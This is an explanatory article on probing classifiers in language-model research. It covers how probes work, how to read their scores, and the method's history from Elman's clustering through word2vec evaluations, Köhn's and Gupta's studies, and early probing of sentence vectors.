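# Probing Neural Networks: How the Method Grew in Language Research and What It Took from Neuroscience

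## What is a probe, and what does its score measure?

A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a known property of an input from the internal activity of a neural network. The property can be almost anything that has labelled examples, such as whether a word is a noun, whether a sentence is in the past tense, or whether a statement is true. Researchers record the network's activity and train the probe on it. If the probe then predicts the property well for new inputs, they conclude that the activity carries information about that property. Neuroscientists were already fitting models of this kind to brain recordings in the early 2000s. The method entered natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, around 2015.

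NLP researchers had a particular reason to want probes. In older systems, as Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) recount in *Schrödinger's Tree*, engineers wrote the features by hand, such as parts of speech, word endings and pieces of sentence structure, so they knew what linguistic information a system had. A neural network learns its own features during training, and these take the form of many unlabelled numbers.

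### Networks, layers and word vectors

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It computes in steps called layers, each made up of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. Without this function, any stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. During training, an algorithm feeds the network many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error, without anyone deciding what an individual unit should represent.

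For a given input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. We can think of this list as a point in space, just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper. With several hundred numbers, nobody can draw the space, but distance and direction in it still have exact meanings.

The simplest representation of a word is a word embedding, a fixed vector that an algorithm learns from the contexts in which the word occurs. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, traces the idea to the linguist Zellig Harris, who proposed in 1954 that words with similar contexts have similar meanings. Embeddings represent meaning through their positions relative to one another, not through their individual numbers. For example, the difference between the vectors for "Canada" and "Ottawa" is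 close to the difference between those for "China" and "Beijing". The weakness of embeddings is that a word has the same vector wherever it appears, so the vector for "bear" mixes the meanings of the animal and the verb.

Later networks compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a summary of what it has read, called the hidden state, after each word. The hidden state just after "bear" serves as the vector for "bear" in that sentence. Information from early words can be lost over many updates, so a popular variant, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds a separate memory cell to help preserve it. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes the whole sequence at once. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention computes a word's new vector by mixing in the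 vectors of other words, near or far, with weights that depend on the words.

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, became the favourite subject of probing studies. Its smaller version has twelve layers, so a ten-word sentence yields 120 vectors, twelve for each word (slightly more in practice, because the model splits rare words into pieces). BERT uses context from both sides of a word, whereas GPT models, which predict the next word, use only what came before. In "Bear with me", the clue that "bear" is a verb comes after the word. An RNN that reads from left to right has not processed that clue when it computes the vector for "bear", so no probe on that vector could recover it.

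### The parts of a probing experiment

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives a notation for the experiment. The probed model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$. Its makers trained it on an original dataset $D_O$ for their own purpose, which in Belinkov's example is labeling texts by sentiment. The model's representation of $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. The probe $g$ takes $f_l(x)$ and returns $\hat{z}$, a prediction of a property $z$ such as part of speech. A probing dataset $D_P$ supplies inputs with the correct values of $z$.

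The experimenter first freezes $f$ so that its weights cannot change. Otherwise, $f$ could learn the property during the experiment, and the score would measure what $f$ is able to learn. The experimenter then runs the inputs of $D_P$ through $f$, records $f_l(x)$ for each, and trains $g$ on some of these recordings and their labels. The experimenter keeps the rest as a test set, because a probe on vectors of several hundred numbers can fit a modest training set by chance, and only examples it wasn't trained on can reveal this.

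The result is a score, usually accuracy, which Belinkov writes as $\text{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$. The score can change with the probe $g$, the labelled sentences $D_P$ or the data $D_O$ used to train the model $f$, although people often quote it as if it described $f$ alone.

The usual choice for $g$ is a linear classifier. Given a vector $h$, it computes the weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ and outputs "noun" if the result is positive and "verb" otherwise. Training finds good values for $w$ and $b$. The boundary between the two outputs is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. It is also flat in 768 dimensions, the length of the vectors in the smaller BERT. Some researchers instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with a hidden layer, whose boundaries can be curved.

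### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a network represents each word with two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and that training on other words has produced the probe $2h_1 - h_2 - 1$. The test set has ten words, six nouns and four verbs. All the numbers here are made up.

| Word | Vector $(h_1, h_2)$ | $2h_1 - h_2 - 1$ | Probe's guess | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1) | 4 | noun | noun |
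| table | (2, 0) | 3 | noun | noun |
| river | (2, 2) | 1 | noun | noun |
| idea | (1, −1) | 2 | noun | noun |
| bread | (3, 3) | 2 | noun | noun |
| race | (1, 2) | −1 | verb | noun |
| eat | (0, 1) | −2 | verb | verb |
| sing | (1, 3) | −2 | verb | verb |
| bring | (0, 2) | −3 | verb | verb |
| know | (−1, 0) | −3 | verb | verb |

The probe gets nine of the ten words right, an accuracy of 90%. A rule that ignores the vectors and always answers "noun" gets six right. This 60% is the majority baseline, and only the 30 points above it count as evidence. If the test set had held nine nouns and one verb, the same rule would have scored 90%, and the probe's result would have provided no evidence. Ten words are also far too few to rule out luck, because a guesser with a 60% chance on each word would get nine or more right about one time in twenty.

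Belinkov illustrates the difficulty of interpreting a score by asking whether a hypothetical 87.8 is high or low. The majority baseline is the least demanding comparison. Some studies also train the same probe on simpler representations, such as word embeddings, to see what the network's use of context has added. Others set an upper bound, such as human performance or the score of a dedicated model trained to predict $z$ directly from the text. Comparisons with untrained networks or random labels are instead used to find out how much the probe itself contributes.

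### Three readings of a good score

If the 90% were real and the test set large, it might show that the vectors contain information about word class, that this information is easy to extract, or that the network uses it. These claims differ a good deal in strength, and early papers often did not clearly distinguish them. Belinkov's review collects the terms they used. Conneau and colleagues wrote in 2018 of "readable tense information", Ettinger and colleagues in 2016 of "extractability", and Belinkov's own group in 2017 treated accuracy as a proxy for the "quality" of a representation. Belinkov complains that such terms were often left undefined.

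Information theory gives an exact meaning to the presence of a property in a representation. If we treat the property $z$ and the representation $h$ as random variables over the inputs, their mutual information, $I(z; h) = H(z) - H(z \mid h)$, is the number of bits of uncertainty about $z$ that knowing $h$ removes. The invented test set has six nouns and four verbs, so the uncertainty $H(z)$ is 0.97 bits. The probe was always right when it answered "noun" and right four times in five when it answered "verb", which leaves 0.36 bits of uncertainty on average. Its answers therefore carry 0.61 bits about word class. The vectors were the probe's only input, so they must carry at least that much, leaving aside the sampling error in such a small test set. In this sense, Belinkov notes, training a probe can be seen as estimating $I(z; h)$.

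However, the presence of information in a layer is a weak finding. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, point to the data processing inequality, the theorem that no computation on a signal can add information about its source. If each layer computes its activations only from the layer below, anything that can be decoded from a late layer can in principle be decoded from an earlier one, or from the raw input. This holds for a layer as a whole, though a single word's vector can gain information from the other words through self-attention. Neuroscientists know the problem as "decoding from the retina". The retina's activity contains enough information to identify a face, but nobody thinks that the retina recognises faces. With a powerful enough probe, then, success at some layer reveals little about what that layer has done.

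How easily information can be extracted depends on the kind of probe. Imagine that all nouns lie near the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and all verbs near (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each. A word's position determines its class, but no straight line gets more than three of the four clusters right, so a linear probe reaches at most 75% accuracy, while a small MLP can reach 100%. Many neuroscientists prefer linear probes because, as Ivanova and colleagues explain, a weighted sum is roughly what the next brain region could compute from its input. A linear probe therefore indicates what that region could readily use. They add that most steps between the layers of a language network are nonlinear, so a linear probe is an imperfect stand-in for the next layer.

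The same arrangement of clusters shows why a poor score is weak evidence that the network does not represent a property. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether benchmark questions were in a model's training data, states the accepted view that when a linear probe fails, it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the place where the researcher looked. Some early authors instead inferred from low accuracy that the network did not represent the property at all.

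The strongest of the three claims is that the network uses the information, and a probe's score cannot establish it. The probe and the network's later layers process the same vector independently. In the invented example, the next layer might multiply $h_1$ by zero. The probe would still score 90%, but the word class it decodes from $h_1$ would have no effect on anything the network does.

A similar gap appears in current language models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model had chosen the wrong answer from about fifty candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of these trials, where chance is about 2%. The correct answer was easy to read from that layer but did not determine the output. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that simple probes could predict the true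 result of a calculation with over 90% accuracy, about as well as they predicted the model's own output. The paper takes this as a sign that the model encodes the correct result even when it gets the sum wrong. It also considers another explanation, that the probes read the operands and learned to do the arithmetic themselves. If so, they should have been able to predict the result from early layers, where the operands were almost perfectly readable, but the result became readable only in deep layers. This is a decent argument against that explanation, though the paper concludes only that the probes probably sharpen partial, noisy information about the result.

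Philosophers also distinguish between information that is present in a network and information the network uses. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern is capable of misrepresenting. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success, but keeps conditions close to the first two. On either account, a probing score alone does not show that a network represents anything.

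Surveys of the field agree on similar limits. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept probing as a way to establish that information is present, compare layers and suggest hypotheses. They reject it as evidence that a model uses the information, because showing that requires intervening on the representation. Sometimes, though, it is enough to know that the information is present. An alarm that flags dangerous behaviour from a model's activations can work whether or not the signal it reads helps cause the behaviour.

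### What researchers probe, and what they test from outside

The framework does not restrict where the numbers come from. Researchers have probed word embeddings, the hidden states of RNNs, vectors for whole sentences and the outputs of transformer layers. Belinkov's definition also includes attention weights, which determine how much the other words affect each word's vector. For a property that involves two words, such as "keys" being the subject of "are", the experimenter joins the two words' vectors end to end and trains the probe on the result.

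Early probes looked for linguistic properties such as part of speech, tense, sentence length, and the grammatical tree of a sentence. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists more recent ones, among them factual knowledge, the truth of a statement, and the correct answer when the model made one up. Researchers must choose each property in advance and find labelled data for it. Belinkov warns that this limits research to existing annotated datasets, many of them only in English, and to properties that researchers already expected to matter.

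Some authors also use the word "probing" for tests that don't look inside the network. Li distinguishes "behavioural probes", which examine a model's responses to carefully built sentences, from "representational probes", which examine its vectors. Kulmizev and Nivre, like Belinkov, use the word only for representational probes. Their standard example of a behavioural test begins "The keys to the cabinet". The verb should agree with "keys", but the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet". The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to "are" and "is" as the next word, and counts the item as correct if "are" is more probable. The test trains no classifier, so there is no risk that a probe has learned the task itself, and it works on any model that assigns probabilities to words.

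A model that reliably prefers "are" must have carried information past "cabinet" that favours a plural verb, but the preference does not show which layer holds that information or in what form. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them in quite different ways. A probe on the vector for "cabinet" can show at which layers the subject's number is readable, but not whether the choice of "are" depended on it.

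## How did the analysis of word embeddings lead to probing?

Researchers were looking inside language networks about thirty years before anyone called this probing. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs. They wanted to model how children learn these forms, so they paid most attention to how its performance changed during training. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) recounts that they also built a miniature version, with eight input units and eight output units, which they could describe exhaustively to see how certain rules appeared in its weights. Nobody can analyze a large network this exhaustively, and later researchers mostly studied activations instead.

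### Elman's word classes

The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman published the best-known early studies of activations between 1989 and 1991. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a simple recurrent network, an early kind of RNN, solely to predict what came next in a sequence. In one experiment, the network read a stream of letters made by joining words from a 15-word vocabulary without spaces. Its prediction error fell over the course of each word and rose at the end, where the next word could begin with many different letters. The rises therefore marked the word boundaries, even though the training data did not label them.

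In another experiment, the network read sentences of two or three words. Elman coded each word as a vector of zeros with a single 1, in a different position for each word. Any two such vectors are equally far apart, so the codes gave no information about which words were similar. After training, he applied hierarchical clustering to the hidden states. This procedure starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, producing a tree. Nouns and verbs fell on separate branches, with smaller branches for classes such as animate nouns and transitive verbs. The network had learned these classes from word order alone. They help it predict the next word, because words of the same class tend to have the same kinds of words after them.

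Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland soon took up the method. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988), they trained Elman's type of network on strings from a small artificial grammar. Their cluster analysis showed that the hidden states encoded useful information about the whole string so far. In 1991 Elman moved on to sentences with nested relative clauses. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Some of these directions corresponded to grammatical properties, such as whether the subject was singular or plural.

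A tree of clusters doesn't show what share of new words would land on the right branch, or how much better that is than guessing. Belinkov and Glass note that researchers still find visualisations hard to evaluate and often fall back on a few examples. Clustering also depends on the distance between whole vectors, so a property that accounts for little of that distance, such as grammatical gender, may not show up in the tree even if every vector contains it. There was also doubt about how much of the tree was due to the network. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a follow-up to Elman's studies, compared several ways of clustering the hidden units. They gave similar results, and the same groups seemed to be implicit in the statistics of the training sequences. A table of which words occur next to each other might have produced a similar tree.

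### How researchers judged embeddings after word2vec

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a program that learns word embeddings from plain text. Its skip-gram method learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it, and its continuous bag-of-words method (CBOW) predicts a word from its surroundings. Kenneth Church, a computational linguist, remarks that word2vec was simple, though not the first, last or best work on such vectors. Many rival methods appeared within two years, and researchers compared them mostly by using similarity ratings, analogies, or how much the vectors improved a larger system.

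The oldest of these is the similarity rating. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, trace it to a list of 65 word pairs from 1965. A later and more popular list, WS-353, has 353 pairs with human ratings from 0 to 10. "Money" and "cash" get 9.15, for example, and "development" and "issue" 3.97. The experimenter computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors in each pair,

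$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\| \, \|w\|}$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is the correlation between the ranking of the pairs by cosine and their ranking by people.

Faruqui and colleagues list seven problems with this test. The raters confused similarity with association, so "cup" and "coffee" count as more similar than "car" and "train". Ambiguous words also cause trouble. "Bank" and "money" are rated 8.5, which penalises a vector for "bank" that also reflects the bank of a river. The lists are short, averaging about 781 pairs, and have no separate test portion, so researchers who tuned their vectors to a list evaluated them on the same pairs. More fundamentally, the test treats only one notion of similarity as correct. A network trained to label parts of speech may reasonably place "cat" near "man" because both are nouns.

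Mikolov and colleagues popularised the analogy test, which uses word vectors to complete analogies such as "debug" is to "debugging" as "scream" is to "screaming". If the vectors for the first three words are $a$, $a^*$ and $b$, the answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine with $a^* - a + b$. Success seemed to show that the vector space encodes a relation, here between a verb and its "-ing" form, as a consistent step in one direction.

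Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that the test often measures how close words are to each other rather than whether their vectors differ in a consistent direction. He used skip-gram vectors and the standard set of analogies, which has 14 categories. When any word could be the answer, the nearest word to $a^* - a + b$ was $b$ itself in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in another 5%. The method only works because researchers exclude the three words in the question. With that exclusion, average accuracy was 60% in one of his three sets of vectors. He then ignored $a$ and $a^*$ and answered with the nearest neighbour of $b$. This still got 24% on average and 70% for plurals, since "bananas" is close to "banana". For plurals, subtracting $a^* - a$ from $b$ instead of adding it still got 45%.

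Linzen also reversed the questions. The step from a city to its state is the same length as the step back, so reversing the questions should not change accuracy if accuracy depends only on consistent steps. Accuracy for US cities and their states fell from 69% to 17%. He attributes this drop to each state having many cities, which cannot all be the same step away from it. However, accuracy for well-known capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though each country has only one capital.

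Part of the trouble lies in the formula. If all vectors have length one, the word $x$ with the highest cosine to $a^* - a + b$ is also the one with the highest value of

$$\cos(x, a^*) - \cos(x, a) + \cos(x, b)$$

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg pointed out in 2014 that an analogy is three similarity judgements added together, so it has the same weaknesses as those judgements. There is still evidence for the regular directions. Linzen's full method beat his baselines in every category, though sometimes narrowly. In 2020 Fournier and colleagues, using other measures, found that word pairs with the same relation point in more similar directions than chance would predict, though the directions are closer to perpendicular than to parallel. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared the vectors with human judgements of how similar two relations are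 and found that the vectors captured some relations much better than others.

Embeddings can also be judged by how much they improve a larger system, which is closer to what engineers care about. In 2014 Tao Lei and colleagues added embeddings to a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, and by up to four points when the input had no part-of-speech labels. In a related experiment by Arne Köhn, a computer scientist at the University of Hamburg, and his colleagues, the parser had no information about word forms, and the gain was five to seven points. The embeddings helped more when the parser had less information about word classes and endings. This suggested that the embeddings contained some of that information, but neither study included a direct test of what they contained.

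### Köhn's classifiers

Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, then tested the vectors directly by training a classifier to predict a word's grammatical properties from its embedding alone. Linguists had already built treebanks, collections of sentences with grammatical labels, in many languages, so he did not need new ratings or analogies. He used treebanks for Basque, English, French, German, Hungarian, Polish and Swedish.

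The seven properties were a word's part of speech, gender, case, number and tense; the part of speech of its head (the word it depends on in the sentence); and its grammatical relation to that head. Köhn left out combinations of language and property that made no sense or lacked labels, such as gender in Basque, which is mostly genderless. The classifier was linear and trained with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights to discourage overfitting.

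For each class $c$, the classifier computes a linear function $f_c$ of the vector, and it chooses the class with the highest value. Köhn compared its accuracy with a majority baseline and an approximate upper bound. Because an embedding ignores context, the classifier must give "put" the same tense everywhere, even though the word can be present or past. At best, it can choose the most common label for each word. Köhn estimated this upper bound from the training data and left out words that did not occur there.

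The table gives the mean accuracy over all tasks for Köhn's six methods. He reported the 200-number results and the changes from them, and the ten-number results were calculated by subtraction.

| Method | How it learns the vectors | 200 numbers per word | 10 numbers per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | predicts neighbouring words from the word | 80.69% | 57.77% |
| CBOW | predicts the word from its neighbours | 80.42% | 64.24% |
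| Dependency-based | like skip-gram, but the neighbours are those in the parse tree | 82.35% | 73.97% |
| CCA | canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique | 80.41% | 62.35% |
| GloVe | fits ratios of how often words occur together | 70.05% | 53.93% |
| Brown clusters | sorts words into a binary tree and records each word's path | not tested | tested, no mean given |

With 200 numbers per vector, three of the methods are nearly tied. GloVe is about ten points behind, although its developers had reported that it beat the others. With ten numbers per vector, skip-gram loses almost 23 points, while the dependency-based vectors lose only eight. The dependency-based vectors had an advantage, since their training text came with automatic parses and two of the seven properties describe a word's place in the parse. But they also did best on nearly all the other tasks, including those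 about word forms. Köhn had no French parses for them, so their mean may not cover exactly the same tests as the others.

These averages combine tasks with very different baselines. Tense and number have few classes, so their majority baselines are fairly high. The clearest result is for part of speech, where skip-gram vectors reached 94.4% with a context window of either 5 or 11 words. In a similar test in 2014, Mohit Bansal and colleagues first sorted the vectors into 1,000 clusters without labels, then assigned a part of speech to each cluster. They got 85.8% with the smaller window and 81.1% with the larger. Köhn suggests that clustering discarded information and that this loss caused the difference between the two windows. If so, Elman's approach could also have missed information that a trained classifier would find.

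Köhn chose a linear classifier partly because it reveals something about the shape of the space. Suppose the classifier assigns two points $x$ and $y$ to class $c$, so that $f_c$ is higher than the function $f_o$ of any other class at both points. Any point between them has the form $z = (1-\lambda)x + \lambda y$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Because the functions are linear,

$$f_c(z) = (1-\lambda)f_c(x) + \lambda f_c(y) > (1-\lambda)f_o(x) + \lambda f_o(y) = f_o(z)$$

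so the classifier assigns $z$ to $c$ as well. The region for each class is therefore convex, meaning that it is in one piece and has no dents. This is true of every such classifier, even one with random weights. If it is also accurate, though, almost all the nouns must lie in one convex region and almost all the verbs in another. Köhn considers this "a fairly strong statement about the structure of the vector space".

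He also says that the members of a class are "clustered" in the region, which slightly overstates the case. A convex region can be very large, and the words in it need not be close together. For example, suppose two nouns are at (10, 1) and (−10, 1) and two verbs are at (10, −1) and (−10, −1). A horizontal line separates the nouns from the verbs, but each noun's nearest neighbour is a verb.

Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze (2016), in *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations*, found much the same situation in an artificial language with masculine and feminine nouns and adjectives. They trained a linear classifier on the nouns' vectors and tested it on the adjectives, and it made no errors with any of six embedding methods. When they tried similarity and analogy tests on two of the methods, a word's nearest neighbour had the wrong gender in 25% and 29% of cases, and analogies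 failed in 14% and 16%. The vectors contained the gender of every word, but it was too small a part of the whole for cosine similarity to detect reliably. They designed the language to make this point, so the size of the gap may be different in real text. However, the choice of test also changed which embeddings looked best on about 60,000 real people, places and things. Skip-gram came first when each entity took the types (such as "politician" or "food") of its nearest neighbour, but only third when a small neural network predicted the types.

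Köhn's own test has a weakness, too. He treated each occurrence of a word in running text as a separate example, so common words appeared in both the training and the test data, with the same vector each time. The classifier could have memorised the labels of some of these words. A linear classifier with 200 inputs cannot memorise a whole vocabulary, but his figures don't show how much of the 94.4% came from memorised words.

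### Countries and cities

At the same conference in Lisbon in September 2015, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues reported an experiment with less room for memorising. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015), they tested whether word vectors contain specific facts. The vector for "Italy" is closer to the vector for "Spain" than to the one for "Germany", but it is not obvious that one could recover Italy's population from it.

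They took skip-gram vectors of 1,000 numbers, learned from 100 billion words of news, for 260 countries and 1,645 cities, and facts about these places from Freebase, a public database. For each attribute they trained a separate logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. They read the result as a probability for yes-or-no attributes, such as membership of the World Bank, and as a rescaled value for numeric attributes, such as latitude. They tested each regression only on countries and cities not used in its training.

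The baseline was the majority answer for yes-or-no attributes and the average for numbers. The upper bound was the same model's score when it was given the Freebase facts themselves as input. For countries, accuracy on yes-or-no attributes was 86% for the baseline, 90% for the model and 96% for the upper bound. Most of the attributes are rare, so the majority baseline is already high and leaves little room for improvement. On the F-score, which gives no credit for correct "no" answers, the baseline scored 0.13, the model 0.51 and the upper bound 0.77.

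For numeric attributes, Gupta and colleagues ranked the test country among all the countries by its predicted value and counted how many places the prediction was off. They divided this count by the number of countries, took the median for each attribute and averaged the medians. The error fell from 0.35 to 0.22 for countries and from 0.35 to 0.25 for cities. Across both kinds of attribute, they reported that the baseline error fell by around 30%.

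The results for single attributes are more revealing than the averages. In this selection, from the countries, lower is better:

| Attribute | Model's error | Baseline's error | Countries with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 | 250 |
| GDP per person | 0.11 | 0.27 | 172 |
| Telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 | 205 |
| Total GDP | 0.22 | 0.34 | 157 |
| Numeric ISO country code | 0.26 | 0.23 | 220 |
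| Date founded | 0.46 | 0.41 | 61 |
| Average rainfall | 0.50 | 0.38 | 4 |

Rainfall and founding dates failed mainly for lack of data. The ISO code failed because it is an arbitrary number, assigned in roughly alphabetical order, and has no effect on how people write about a country. An embedding summarises the typical contexts of a word, so even a sentence that stated the code would barely change the embedding. GDP per person does better than total GDP because writers describe Luxembourg as rich and India as poor, whatever the size of their economies. Gupta and colleagues call attributes like GDP per person "contextually supported".

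The model predicted calling codes well because they follow geography, though at first they seem as arbitrary as ISO codes. Codes that begin with 2 are mostly African, and those that begin with 4 belong to western and northern Europe. The vectors contain information about a country's location, which helps predict its code. A probe can therefore succeed on a property that the vectors contain only through its correlation with another.

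The model predicted location better than any other attribute. The cosine between two cities' vectors had a correlation of −0.45 with the real distance between them (negative because a higher cosine means closer), while distances calculated from the predicted coordinates had a correlation of 0.88. For countries, the figures were −0.36 and 0.49. Supervised training had picked out geographical information that the overall similarity of the vectors mixed with culture and much else. In the raw vectors, Spanish and German cities were much farther apart than on the map, and this distortion disappeared in the predictions. Other distortions remained, such as the placing of Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near the better-known islands of Mauritius and the Seychelles. Researchers have since used similar probes to look for place and time in large language models.

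### Were these the first probing studies?

Belinkov calls the papers by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues "perhaps the first studies that can be cast in the framework" of probing. Neither paper uses the word "probe" for its classifier, so whether they were the first probing studies depends on what counts as probing.

A candidate from six years earlier is *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), by Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan. Gupta and colleagues credit it with showing that distance between places in a space of word vectors reflects physical distance to some extent, which partly answers the question they studied themselves. But the finding as they describe it concerns distances within the space, so it corresponds to the −0.45 for cities. Reaching 0.88 required a model trained on known coordinates. If a probe is defined as a supervised model, the 2009 study found geographical information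 without using one.

Other work fits the definition better. In 2008 Tom Mitchell and colleagues predicted brain activity from word statistics, and in 2012 Brendan Johns and Michael Jones mapped word vectors to properties of concepts. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they share a method with both. But these earlier models predicted only numerical values, and Mitchell's group wanted to learn about the brain. The closest rival is a study that Dana Rubinstein and colleagues presented in July 2015, two months before the Lisbon conference, which predicted attributes of common nouns from their vectors. If Gupta's study counts as probing, this one seems to count too. Earlier that summer, Omer Levy and colleagues had examined classifiers that predict from two word vectors whether one word is a kind of the other, as a cat is a kind of animal. They found that the classifiers mostly learned whether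 a word was a general term like "animal" and made little use of the other word. So researchers were already questioning what a classifier had really learned by the time Köhn's paper appeared.

Belinkov was therefore right to write "perhaps". Köhn arguably made the first broad comparison in the form that later studies used, with several models, many properties, a simple classifier and a baseline. Belinkov also writes that both Köhn and Gupta's team wanted to evaluate embeddings in more detail than testing them in larger systems allowed. This describes Köhn well, although he was equally dissatisfied with similarity and analogy tests. Gupta and colleagues were less interested in evaluation than in connecting the general meanings that word vectors capture with facts about particular things in the world.

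### The RepEval workshop

By August 2016, enough researchers were dissatisfied with the usual tests to hold a workshop on the problem, RepEval, in Berlin. Linzen's paper and the one by Faruqui and colleagues both appeared there. In the introduction to the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Evaluating Vector-Space Representations for NLP* (2016), the organisers counted up to 23 benchmarks for testing embeddings directly, most of which relied on human ratings of word pairs. They asked for new tests that were easy to run and would predict how useful embeddings were in applications.

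Billy Chiu, Anna Korhonen and Sampo Pyysalo showed at the workshop how badly the existing tests predicted performance on practical tasks. They trained skip-gram vectors on 3.8 billion words, varying only the context window, from one word to thirty. They scored the vectors on ten lists of word pairs and then used them to label parts of speech, find phrases and find names. As the window grew, the correlation with human ratings on WS-353 rose from 0.62 to 0.70, but part-of-speech accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.3% and the score for finding phrases fell from 0.91 to 0.86. Anyone who chose vectors by their WS-353 score would have chosen poor ones for these tasks. Of the ten lists, only SimLex-999, whose raters were told to distinguish similarity from association, predicted task performance well. The study covers one embedding method and three rather similar tasks, so the ratings might still predict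 performance elsewhere.

The critics did not agree on a replacement. Faruqui and colleagues recommended testing vectors on the task they were needed for, and accepted that each task would produce its own ranking. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze objected that such a test does not explain why one set of vectors does better than another. They preferred to use classifiers that test for one property at a time, as Köhn had done. In 2022, *Just Rank* still described similarity ratings as the standard test for word and sentence vectors. It repeated the criticisms that similarity was vaguely defined and that the ratings had little relevance to applications, and proposed EvalRank, which counts only the highly similar pairs.

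At RepEval, Köhn examined whether his classification tasks could substitute for measuring a parser's performance. Another paper there, by Allyson Ettinger and colleagues, applied simple classifiers to the vectors of whole sentences and had the word "probing" in its title. The organisers had limited the workshop to general-purpose vectors and explicitly excluded the internal representations that a deep network learns and uses for a single task. Probing studies were beginning to examine those representations that year.

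## How did probing spread to sentence vectors and recurrent networks?

Between August and December 2016, several research groups trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of neural networks to find out what the networks had learned. They gave the method at least four names. In translation, single networks were by then replacing older systems and their hand-written features. Engineers trained such a network end to end, adjusting all its weights together to improve the final translation. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) observed that these networks matched or outperformed the older systems, but that researchers knew little about what the networks had learned.

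The usual design had an encoder, often an LSTM, that turned a sentence into one or more vectors, and a decoder that produced the translation from them. Researchers also trained encoders only for their vectors, threw the decoder away and fed the vectors to other systems. As with word embeddings, they compared encoders by their scores on practical tasks, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A high score sometimes came from a shortcut. In SICK, a popular test of whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, a program could find 86.4% of the contradictions just by looking for a negation.

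### Roles, length and word order in sentence vectors

In their RepEval workshop paper, *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) cited that figure as a reason to test for one kind of information at a time. They wanted to know whether a sentence vector contains who did what to whom. One task they proposed is to pick out the sentences in which a professor recommends someone. The other sentences also contain "professor" and "recommend", so the words alone don't distinguish the two groups, and word order can mislead. For example, "The school that hired the professor recommended the researcher" contains the string "the professor recommended", but the school did the recommending.

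Their first, simpler experiments compared three kinds of sentence vector. Two were averages of word embeddings, one using GloVe and the other Paragram. The third, skip-thought, came from a recurrent encoder trained to predict the sentences before and after the current one. The probe was a logistic regression trained on 1,000 sentences and tested on 500. It detected the word "school" perfectly from all three kinds of vector. It also recognised sentences that mentioned a human, with accuracies of 99.9% for GloVe, 90.5% for Paragram and 99.0% for skip-thought, even though the human nouns in the test set had not appeared in its training set. The last task was to tell whether the school was doing the action or undergoing it. Accuracy was 91% for skip-thought and about 48% for both averages, compared with 50% for guessing.

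Averaged word vectors had to fail because "the school recommended the professor" and "the professor recommended the school" contain the same words, so their averages are identical and no probe could tell them apart. The skip-thought result is harder to interpret. The sentences varied only between active and passive, and Ettinger and colleagues acknowledged that a fairly simple rule about word order could solve the task. The 91% score therefore shows that skip-thought vectors retain some word order, but the probe may have used nothing else. In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) returned to the problem with a larger set of generated sentences whose structure they controlled.

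In the same month as the workshop, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, published a study of more basic properties. They complained that sentence vectors were "opaque" and that researchers had no good way to compare them. Their tasks were auxiliary in the sense that nobody had trained the encoders on them. The probe was an MLP with one hidden layer, and it had to predict three things:

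- the length of the sentence, sorted into eight ranges, where always choosing the most common range gives 20.1%;
- whether a given word occurs in the sentence, where guessing gives 50%;
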